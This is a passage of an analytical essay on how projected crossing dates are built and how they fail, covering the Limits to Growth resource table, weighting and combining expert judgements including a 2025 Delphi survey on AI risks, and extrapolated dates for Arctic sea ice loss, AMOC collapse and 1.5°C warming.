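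The book had cited a 500% rise in mercury's price over twenty years as an early sign of scarcity, but later prices show how unreliable that sign is. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* reports that a flask cost $150 in the United States in the early 2000s and $2,000 to $3,000 about a decade later, although American manufacturers had cut their use by more than 90% since the early 1990s. The magazine attributes the increase to a shortage of recycled mercury, bans, and demand from small-scale gold miners, who use mercury to extract gold.

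### Whether the table predicted anything

Critics have long treated the table as a list of failed forecasts. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* cites 36 years for copper, 26 for lead and 13 for mercury to show how dire the modellers thought things were, though it mentions that these figures assume constant use of known reserves. A review titled *The limits to growth*, on the website of the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, defends the book, arguing that the oil figure only recorded what people knew in 1970. Similarly, oil companies that declared forty years of reserves in 2000 weren't forecasting that oil would run out in 2040.

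The review is right about the static column. The exponential column is harder to defend, because the book describes it in two ways. A note under the table defines it as the number of years that known reserves will last if use keeps growing at the average rate, which is a projection. The main text calls the same number "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming that growth continues, which replaces "reserves" with "resource" and adds "probable". It then says that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". This wording comes very close to a forecast under the IPCC's rule that a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it most likely.

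The team does warn in the next paragraph that real availability depends on much more complicated factors. It ran a separate model of chromium in which rising costs make buyers economise and switch to other metals. In that model chromium lasted 125 years, compared with 95 under the exponential index and 420 under the static one, and doubling the reserves extended this to 145. So the team knew that its index was crude, and readers who quoted bare dates left out its warning. But the condition attached to "probable lifetime" concerns only growth in use. The other condition, that nobody adds to the reserves, appears only indirectly, through the fivefold column. The lifetimes in that column look like generous upper limits, but gold and copper have both outlasted them.

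Defenders often reply that the team never made predictions. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, by eoinaldo, quotes the climate scientist Johan Rockström praising Meadows for always stressing this. The 1972 book does describe its results as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", but this refers to the graphs from its world model in a later chapter, not to the table. The book also made one bolder statement about minerals, that most of the important ones would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, which can't be checked until the 2070s.

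### The world model and its critics

The world model, World3, uses a single generalised resource in place of the table's nineteen. This resource interacts with population, food, industry and pollution. In the standard run, the world economy grows and then collapses during the twenty-first century. The model could be right about the world even if the table is wrong about gold, or vice versa.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, began his attack in 1973 with a paper on World3's predecessor, the model that the engineer Jay Forrester had published in *World Dynamics*. He wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". The chemist Ugo Bardi, who sides with the modellers, recounts the dispute in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation, linking birth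 rates to living standards, held everything else constant and compared the result with real countries, where everything else varies. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell with income roughly as they do in the data. This is a good answer about birth rates, but it doesn't address the complaint about minerals, which concerned what the model left out.

Researchers at the University of Sussex pressed that complaint in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that the results depended heavily on a few assumptions, which they thought too pessimistic. The MIT team replied that the Sussex group was applying small-scale reasoning to a global problem and had no alternative model to offer. The objection most relevant to the table came from Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker of the research institute Resources for the Future. They told the US Congress that the MIT team let population, capital and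 pollution grow exponentially but allowed technology to improve only in occasional steps. The index likewise applies compound growth to use but only a single fivefold increase to reserves.

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, put a number on the missing technology. He assumed that population grows by 1% a year, that people use up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year, and that capital and labour can partly replace land and minerals. Income per person then keeps rising as long as technical progress, $h$, satisfies

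$$h > 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0025.$$

The first term is the drag from fixed land and scarce minerals as the population grows, and the second is the drag from depletion. Technological progress of 0.25% a year is enough to avoid decline, and rich countries had historically managed 1% to 2%. With no progress, the same model goes into decline. Nordhaus found the book's tests with doubled resources unconvincing because they did not change the assumption about technology.

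He did not claim to have proved that growth can continue, which he conceded is an empirical question. He also conceded that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but can't prevent it. His own figures for American mining were mixed. From 1973 to 1989, output per hour rose by 6% a year in copper mines but fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas.

Later researchers compared the model's scenarios with what happened. Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run well and the runs with more technology or deliberate restraint less well. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data and more variables. The encyclopedia entry *The Limits to Growth* describes her result as broadly consistent with the 1972 projections, with growth peaking and then declining by around 2040 unless resource use changes. These are better tests than the table offers, but they mostly cover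 years when the model still projected growth. A good match up to 2000 is therefore only modest support for a later collapse. The 1960 population curve also fitted well for decades after its central assumption had failed.

The modellers did worse where they committed to an early turning point. According to Nordhaus, the baseline in their 1992 update had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades. The world's food supply per person has instead risen since 1994. In Herrington's comparison, the original standard run was no longer among the closest matches, and one of the two best-fitting runs was a version of it that starts with twice the resources.

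## How experts' scores are weighted and combined, 1991 to 2026

The 1972 table used tons of ore and yearly consumption, which anyone could look up. Many dangers have no comparable quantities to count, so people who want a number for them ask experts. The Doomsday Clock's board discusses the setting until everyone agrees. The usual alternative is to collect separate scores and combine them with a formula, which outsiders can at least check. Whoever writes the formula has to decide how much weight to give each component and each expert. The component weights alone can move a crossing date by more than a year without visibly changing the index.

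### Where the weights come from

An index builder who doesn't want to choose the weights alone can ask experts for them. The OECD handbook describes a method called budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the components and the average shares become the weights. The handbook advises against using it for more than ten or twelve components, because experts start to contradict themselves. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think governments have neglected rather than what matters most. In an index of danger, a small hazard could then get a large weight because nobody is working on it.

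Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, ask experts a more precise question. They rescale each measure of a company's security environment to run from 0 to 1, then ask what level of the second measure, with all others at zero, would be as unsafe as a level of 0.7 on the first measure alone. If the expert answers 0.3, then 0.7 times the first weight must equal 0.3 times the second. With only two measures, the weights are therefore 0.3 and 0.7. The question makes clear that the weights in an average set the rate at which a rise in one component makes up for a fall in another.

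Most index builders weight components equally, but overlap between components can make their effective weights unequal. If three of five equally weighted components measure spending in slightly different ways, spending makes up 60% of the index. The OECD handbook calls this double counting. It doesn't recommend dropping every correlated component, since correlated measures can still describe different things.

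The handbook also compares several sets of weights for an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second with weights derived from experts' comparisons of pairs of components, because technology exports and university education then make up 46% of the total weight instead of 25%.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes sense for an index of development, where one success shouldn't offset three failures. In another of the handbook's examples, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets only 2.14 if the index uses the fourth root of their product, while a country with four scores of 6 gets 6, although both average 6. The same method can hide a serious hazard in an index of risk, where low scores are good. A score of 96 for nuclear war and three scores of 1 would combine to about 3. Multiplying suits a catastrophe that happens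 only when all its causes are present, but if any one hazard could cause it alone, even averaging understates the risk.

### The same level, different dates

Suppose the invented index that stood at 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50 is the equal-weighted average of two components, a fast-rising one that scored 10, 15, 24, 36 and 52 and a slow-rising one that scored 30, 35, 40, 44 and 48. The table shows what happens if the makers change the weights and fit an exponential curve to the new totals as before.

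| Weights, fast/slow | Reading in year 0 | Reading in year 4 | Fitted growth per year | Curve reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 16.0 | 50.8 | 34% | Year 6.3 |
| 50/50 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 26% | Year 7.0 |
| 30/70 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 20% | Year 7.9 |

The latest readings differ by only 1.6 points, but the wait from year 4 to the crossing is about 70% longer in the last row than in the first. Critics who checked only the current level would therefore wrongly conclude that the weights hardly matter. The readings are close because the two components happen to be at 52 and 48 in year 4, and any average of them must lie in between. But the components grow at about 52% and 12% a year, and the weights determine which one dominates the fitted curve. Fitted alone, the fast component would cross in year 5.5 and the slow one in year 10.1. By changing the weights, the index's makers could get any date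 in that range while reporting a current level of about 50.

Multiplying the component scores has a similar effect. The square root of 52 × 48 is almost exactly 50, but a curve through the multiplied scores reaches 100 in year 6.5 instead of year 7.0. Multiplying lowers the early readings, where the components were furthest apart, so the growth looks steeper.

Rescaling can matter more than either choice. If the makers had placed the fast component's 100 mark twice as far from zero, all its scores would be half as large. With the stated weights still at 50/50, the index would now stand at 37 and would cross the threshold in year 9.3.

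All these dates also require the fast component to exceed 100. If scores are capped at 100, the index cannot cross the threshold, whatever the weights, until the slow component also reaches 100, which happens in year 10.1 if its trend holds.

### A weight is not an influence

Even when the weights are public, they don't show how much each component affects the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose measuring the influence directly. Let $y$ be the index and $x_i$ one of its components. Their measure, the main effect, is

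$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[y \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

A component's main effect is the fraction of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were held fixed. When the index rises in a straight line with the component, the main effect equals the square of the correlation between them.

In their example, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. Each score has a variance of 1. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The variance of the sum of the three scores is 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. The covariance of publications with the sum is 1, so their main effect is 1²/4.4, or 0.227. For teaching, the covariance is 1.7 and the main effect is 1.7²/4.4, or 0.657. Teaching therefore has almost three times the influence of publications,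 although the dean weighted them equally.

Real indices show the same gap. The United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009 gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income 33%, but the main effects of all four components lay between about 77% and 84%. People in rich countries tend to have long lives and good schools, so each component ranks countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of measures each had a weight of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth, because of negative correlations between the groups. Adjusting the weights often can't fix this. In four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried, matching each component's influence to its stated importance would have required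 at least one negative weight.

The main effect works well for rankings of countries, but it's less useful for a single series over time, because components that all rise will correlate with the total. In the invented index, the weights move the crossing date by more than a year and a half, even though the squared correlations under equal weights, 99% for the fast component and 97% for the slow one, suggest that the weights make little difference there too. A better check for a trend is each component's share of the rise. The equal-weighted index rose 30 points in four years, and the fast component contributed 21 of them, or 70%, although its weight was only 50%.

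### Test questions for experts

The makers then have to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The mean is 10% and the median is 3%. The fifth expert's answer accounts for most of the mean, but the median would still be 3% if that answer were 5%. The median is safer against a careless answer, but it discards useful information if the fifth expert knows something the others don't.

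Roger Cooke's Classical Model of 1991 tries to settle whose answers deserve more weight by testing the experts first. They answer a set of seed questions from their field, whose true values the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The true value should fall below the range in 5% of cases, above it in 5%, and in each half of the range in 45%. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. If $s_k$ is the share of true values that fell in part $k$ and $p_k$ the share that should have, then for $N$ questions the analyst computes

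$$T = 2N \sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution. The table shows the score for twenty questions, assuming that the misses split evenly between too high and too low, and the hits split evenly above and below the median.

| True values outside the 90% range, out of 20 | Calibration score |
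|---|---|
| 2 (as expected) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

Experts could score well by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

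Few experts score well on calibration. Calleo finds that 75% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies scored below 0.05. Because the scores fall so steeply, the method usually puts nearly all the weight on one or two people, which a reader is unlikely to guess from the size of the panel. In a study of political violence, all fifteen experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and one of them still received 98% of the weight.

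### Whether the tests beat equal weights

In an early comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens, the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But they judged the forecasts by Cooke's own score and on the same seed questions that had set the weights. This favored the method, because it had picked the experts who did best on those questions.

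Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later analysed 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Their baseline combined the experts' median answers with equal weights. Combining the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median improved on this baseline by 65% with performance weights and by 46% with equal weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers, which any panel can do without testing its experts.

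Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off is a further problem. He simulated panels of eight experts, weighted them by their answers to twenty seed questions and tested the weights on new questions. With the cut-off, errors ranged from 6% smaller than under equal weights to 1% larger. Without it, weaker experts kept some weight, and errors were 13% to 19% smaller than under equal weights. In a simulation the analyst knows who the good experts are, so this is evidence about the mechanism more than about real panels. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models and finds that equal weights are competitive when every model is strong but fragile when unreliable ones join.

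The deepest dispute is whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe an exchange between Cooke and two critics, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. The critics argue that the test mainly rewards skill at stating probabilities, so someone who knows little but hedges well can outrank an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that calibration is what he wants to measure, and he sees no reason to think it disappears when the questions change. His answer is persuasive when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones, but weaker for an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody can write a seed question with a known answer about an event that has never happened.

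The seed questions can also be too similar. In the political violence study, eight of the 21 asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An unexpected worldwide surge would make a good forecaster wrong on all eight, and Cooke's formula would count eight separate failures. Calleo's baseline estimate is that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 unrelated ones.

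On balance, the evidence favours some weighting by performance where good test questions exist, and equal weights are reasonable where they don't. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert judgements beat simple ones.

### What 272 experts said about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise of this kind for AI, used the Delphi method and had no test questions. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34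 and 163 raters.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" went up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. For a scenario in which organisations and governments did nothing new about AI, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

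| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

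The average severity hides differences between risks because it treats the five levels as equally spaced. A risk that is certain to be substantial scores 3, and so does one with even chances of being negligible or catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe is more informative, and it differs by five percentage points between the first and third rows even though their average severity is the same.

The count of 18 depends on the 10% level and on how the severity levels are defined. Saeri and colleagues state that 10% is a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, and that small changes in the severity definitions could move individual risks across it. After pilot tests, they had already raised the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which left a loss of $50 billion fitting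 neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". The interval for false information also includes values below 10%.

The caution is in a footnote, and the study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the 18 risks and omits it. The paper argues in its discussion that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, which gives the 10% line more importance than a merely descriptive level should have.

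Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability, since they didn't ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. One disaster could also count under several headings, for example if an AI system with dangerous capabilities helped someone build a weapon. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were treated as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would come out at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

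### A wider panel and better evidence

A panel of 272 gives a steadier average than a panel of 30, so a second panel recruited in the same way would probably give a similar answer. The intervals in the table measure how much the average would vary between such panels, but they don't show how far the whole panel may be from the truth.

The size of the panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If each pair of experts' errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ experts are worth only

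$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.25, 34 experts are worth 3.7 independent ones and 272 are worth 4.0. No panel of any size could be worth more than four. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but experts who read the same papers and see each other's reasons between rounds are unlikely to have independent errors.

The experts may also share a bias. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists are AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. To qualify, panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Stricter versions of these requirements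 might not help much, because Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

Rae and Alexander point out that agreement is necessary for accuracy, since experts who contradict each other can't all be right. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and here it was limited. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

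Better evidence would have to come from outside the panel. Cybercrime estimates can be compared with past losses. For newer risks, researchers could ask the same experts to forecast events due within a year, then use the results to weight their longer forecasts or at least to show how often they're right. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to humanity's survival and recommended wider use of the Delphi method and other structured surveys of experts. They also found that researchers often keep citing badly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

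## Projected dates for climate thresholds, 2007 to 2026

Climate researchers seldom need expert scores, because satellites, ships and weather stations have recorded the relevant quantities for decades, in some cases for more than a century. They have extrapolated these records to produce well-known dates for the loss of Arctic summer ice, the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents, and 1.5°C of global warming. The records are far longer than the invented index's five readings, and other researchers have checked the dates, either by waiting or by redoing the calculation.

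### Summer ice in the Arctic

Arctic sea ice shrinks to a minimum each September. Researchers usually call the ocean "nearly ice-free" when less than a million square kilometres of ice is left, since some thick ice will probably survive north of Greenland and Canada after the rest has gone. In early 2007 the IPCC projected that the ocean would reach this point near the end of the century. But Wang and Overland, in *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?*, found published dates as early as 2012.

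The earliest projected dates came from extending recent trends. In December 2007 Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told a conference that Arctic summer sea ice could be gone by 2013. In 2012 Maslowski and colleagues extended a straight line through estimates of ice volume since 1996 and got 2016, plus or minus three years, which they described as a lower bound. That same year Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University told The Guardian that he expected the final collapse of the ice in 2015 or 2016.

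There was a good reason to use ice volume, which is area times thickness. The Arctic had lost 75% of its ice volume since the 1980s, according to ARCUS (2013), a consortium of Arctic research institutions, and volume was falling faster than extent. But satellites measured extent directly, whereas the volume series came from a computer model.

The choice of curve mattered even more. Suppose the volume fell by 75% from 1980 to 2012, and "nearly ice-free" means one sixteenth of the 1980 volume. A straight line through those two points reaches that level in 2020. An exponential curve through the same points halves the volume every 16 years and reaches it in 2044. Starting the line later in the record, when ice was disappearing faster, or letting the loss accelerate brings the date forward to the mid-2010s.

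*When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (Overland and Wang, 2013) compared three ways of estimating the date. Extrapolating ice volume gave 2020 or earlier. Assuming several more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave 2030, plus or minus ten years. Climate models gave 2040 or later, even though Overland and Wang used only a subset of models with rapid ice loss. They did not think any one approach was fully preferable to the others, and *Arctic nearly free of summer sea ice*, a press release from Overland's agency, NOAA, gave the date as "before 2050 and possibly within the next decade or two".

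The extrapolated dates have proved wrong. Overland (2014), in *When Will the Summer Arctic Be Nearly Sea Ice-Free?*, reported that the minimum extent of Arctic sea ice was 3.4 million square kilometres in 2012 and 5.1 million a year later. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice has reached minimum extent for 2025* (2025) put the September 2025 minimum at 4.60 million, more than four times the ice-free threshold. The 2012 record low still stood, so the sudden losses expected under the second approach had not occurred in the thirteen years since.

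Arctic sea ice did decline, however. According to the US data centre NSIDC, the 19 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 19 years. ICCI's *Record-Low 2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum* (2026) reports that the winter maximum in March 2026 was the smallest in 48 years, at 14.29 million square kilometres, and ICCI's *2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum Among Lowest on Record* (2026) reports that ice volume was also the lowest for the time of year. Older climate models, by contrast, had projected too slow a decline. Overland and Wang pointed out that the 2012 minimum, 49% below the average for 1979 to 2000, didn't fit projections of an ice-free summer in 2070 or later.

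One physical reason for the slowdown is that thin ice regrows faster in winter than thick ice does. As the old, thick ice disappeared, annual volume loss could shrink, and a line fitted to the years of rapid loss could not account for that. The slowdown may not last. Once it ends, the remaining ice could melt more quickly (Mongabay, 2025).

### From temperature wobbles to a collapse date

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Researchers fear that fresh water from rain and melting ice could tip it into a much weaker state from which it wouldn't easily recover. Nobody knows how much fresh water that would take, so there is no agreed threshold to extend a trend to. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to infer the threshold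 from how the circulation fluctuates.

Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used monthly sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that cools when the current weakens. They removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the global sea surface, because they judged that the region would otherwise warm about twice as fast as the average. Climate scientists call a series that stands in for direct measurements in this way a fingerprint.

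In this theory, the system behaves like a ball in a valley. Random weather knocks the ball about, and the slopes push it back. If the valley gets shallower, the ball rolls further from the bottom and takes longer to return. The variance of the series then rises, and so does its autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one month's value and the next. These increases are called early-warning signals. The tipping point comes when the valley flattens out completely and the ball rolls away.

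The Ditlevsens describe the fingerprint $X$ with the equation

$$dX = -\left(A(X-m)^2 + \lambda\right)dt + \sigma\,dB.$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the pressure on the system. It starts below zero, and the stable state disappears when it reaches zero. $A$ sets the time scale, $m$ is the value of $X$ at the tipping point, and the last term is random noise of strength $\sigma$. Near the stable state, the rate at which a disturbance fades is

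$$\alpha = 2\sqrt{A|\lambda|},$$

and the variance is $\gamma^2 = \sigma^2/2\alpha$. Combining the two gives the distance to the tipping point in terms of quantities that the data can supply:

$$A|\lambda| = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{4\gamma^2}\right)^2.$$

If the noise stays constant and the variance doubles, the distance falls to a quarter. The variance would rise sharply near the end, but the distance falls in a straight line if the pressure rises steadily, so the Ditlevsens could extend that line to zero. They calculated the distance in a moving 55-year window and found the best fit when the decline began in 1924. The distance started at 2.34 year⁻² and would take 133 years to reach zero, which gives 2057.

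Their second estimate uses the parameter values that make the whole observed series most probable, instead of relying on a window. It gives 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. To get the interval, they simulated a thousand histories from the fitted equation and estimated the tipping date for each. Even if the estimate is right, the date is when the stable state disappears, and a random shock could tip the circulation earlier.

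Although the data end in 2020, the last 50-year window is centred on 1995, when 71 of the 133 years to the projected collapse had passed, so the extrapolation covers the remaining 62. On the fitted line, the variance in 1995 should have been about 46% above its original level. If improved measurement caused part of that increase and the true rise was 20%, the same arithmetic would put the tipping point in 2156.

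The published interval has also changed. The preprint of April 2023 gave 2034 to 2128, and the article that July gave 2025 to 2095. Scimex's summary for journalists, *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, described the article's interval as a collapse "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095". The Ditlevsens then found a coding error, which they explained in the data archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024). Fixing it moved the estimate by eight years. The journal published their *Author Correction* in 2025, two years after the article and in the first year of the article's original interval.

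### Other data and another curve

The Ditlevsens tested how much their central date depended on subtracting the global warming twice. Subtracting it once, as earlier researchers had done, moved the date from 2065 to 2123, while subtracting it three times gave 2068. They defended subtracting it twice because this best matched estimates of the current's strength from ship surveys. But an oceanographer quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2023 objected that there were only five of these surveys and that other scientists had long rejected the severe decline the Ditlevsens inferred from them.

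Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, kept the Ditlevsens' second method and changed the data. They used three reconstructions of sea surface temperature and three fingerprints, including one that compares the North Atlantic with the South Atlantic. When the method gave a tipping date, it fell between 2050 and 8065. One reconstruction comes in 200 versions that reflect measurement uncertainty, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of these versions gave no date.

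The early record is much thinner than the recent one, which is the main problem with the data. Few ships measured the temperature in the nineteenth century, and the reconstruction the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values close to the long-term average. This barely affects the average, but it makes early temperatures look less variable than they were. As measurements become more frequent, the variance rises even if the ocean hasn't changed. Of the datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only this one shows variance increasing over the whole period. A 150-year record can therefore be good enough to estimate the temperature trend but not the trend in variance.

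Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to simulated systems whose future they knew. When every assumption held, it outperformed two alternatives, so the Ditlevsens had chosen a reasonable tool for their model. But it always produced a tipping date, even for a simulated system that couldn't tip and whose random disturbances just lasted longer over time. In the fitted equation, disturbances to the AMOC fade in about four months, while climate models show the strongest swings over periods of 5 to 100 years. Researchers using the method could easily mistake one of those slow swings for an approach to collapse.

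The calculation also assumes that the pressure on the current keeps rising at the historical rate. The Ditlevsens note that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration in the air, which governs the gas's warming effect, has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues say this rise would continue only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil fuel economy.

Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, made the most damaging change by altering the curve. The Ditlevsens' equation is quadratic in $X$, and a quadratic of this form always loses its stable state when $\lambda$ passes zero. Morr and colleagues added a cubic term, which allows either a collapse or a smooth decline. The cubic fitted the same data at least as well and scored better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.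 Its best fit has no collapse, yet when they generated a thousand artificial histories from this cubic model and applied the original method to them, it typically dated a collapse to around the middle of this century.

Choosing the quadratic guarantees a date, just as choosing the hyperbola did in the population equation of 1960. The usual defence is that all tipping points of this type look quadratic close up. Ben-Yami and colleagues accept that, but nobody knows whether the AMOC is close enough for it to apply. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that a random shock or a rapid change in conditions can also tip a system without it reaching this kind of threshold.

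| Version of the estimate | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Global warming subtracted once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Global warming subtracted three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |
| No penalty on small values of $A$ | – | 2042–2834 |
| Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about $A$ | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Cubic equation | No collapse | – |

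The penalty in the fourth row keeps the fit away from small values of $A$, where the estimates become unstable, and also keeps the interval narrow. In one test, Morr and colleagues simulated a system due to tip in 3924, and the original procedure's "95%" interval contained that date in almost none of the runs. For a system due to tip in 2174, about 15% of the runs produced an interval at least as early as the published one. They also found that the Ditlevsens had averaged the temperatures without fully correcting for the smaller area of grid cells near the pole, and had included cells covered by ice. After both problems were corrected, the fingerprint no longer passed the Ditlevsens' first test for unusually high variance and autocorrelation.

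The Ditlevsens conceded in their article that the uncertainty would be larger if their model were wrong, and that a collapse might be only partial. They argued that the stakes were too high to ignore the signals. That is a fair reason to monitor the current and cut emissions, but it doesn't support the interval, which they presented with "high confidence".

*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used reconstructed ocean data and put the average tipping date at 2050, with a 10–90% range of 2037 to 2064. The paper acknowledges that its agreement with the Ditlevsens' estimate may be a coincidence. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) again found large errors and biases when it extrapolated variance or autocorrelation to a date.

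The critics are closer to the Ditlevsens on whether the current is becoming less stable. Maya Ben-Yami and Niklas Boers, who reject the dates, co-wrote *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025). Detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions than dating a tipping point, and researchers can check it across several fingerprints. Others doubt that the current has weakened at all so far (*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, 2026).

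Climate models mostly project that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will weaken but keep flowing. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse warming or large inputs of fresh water, and in every one, winds over the Southern Ocean sustained a weakened AMOC. But the AMOC may be too stable in these models, and *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the IPCC has lowered its confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly this century. The evidence justifies concern about a collapse but is not enough to predict the decade in which one would occur.

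### A straight line to 1.5°C

The Copernicus Climate Change Service, the European Union's climate monitoring programme, publishes a crossing date calculated by a much simpler method. Its global temperature trend monitor fits a straight line to the last 30 years of global temperatures, measured against the 1850 to 1900 average, and extends it to 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. The service presents this projection as the date on which warming would reach the limit if it continued at the recent pace.

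The projection uses a straight line rather than an exponential curve, which suits a temperature difference because its zero point is set by convention. Warming of 0.17°C per decade would cover a remaining 0.5°C in 29 years, and warming of 0.25°C per decade would cover a remaining 0.1°C in four years.

Those round figures roughly match the changes in the monitor's projected date for reaching 1.5°C. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, that date was 2045. By late 2023 it was 2034. Copernicus described the change as 19 years lost, because eight years had passed and the date had moved eleven years closer. In January 2026 the service put long-term warming at about 1.4°C and said that at the current rate the limit could be reached by the end of the decade.

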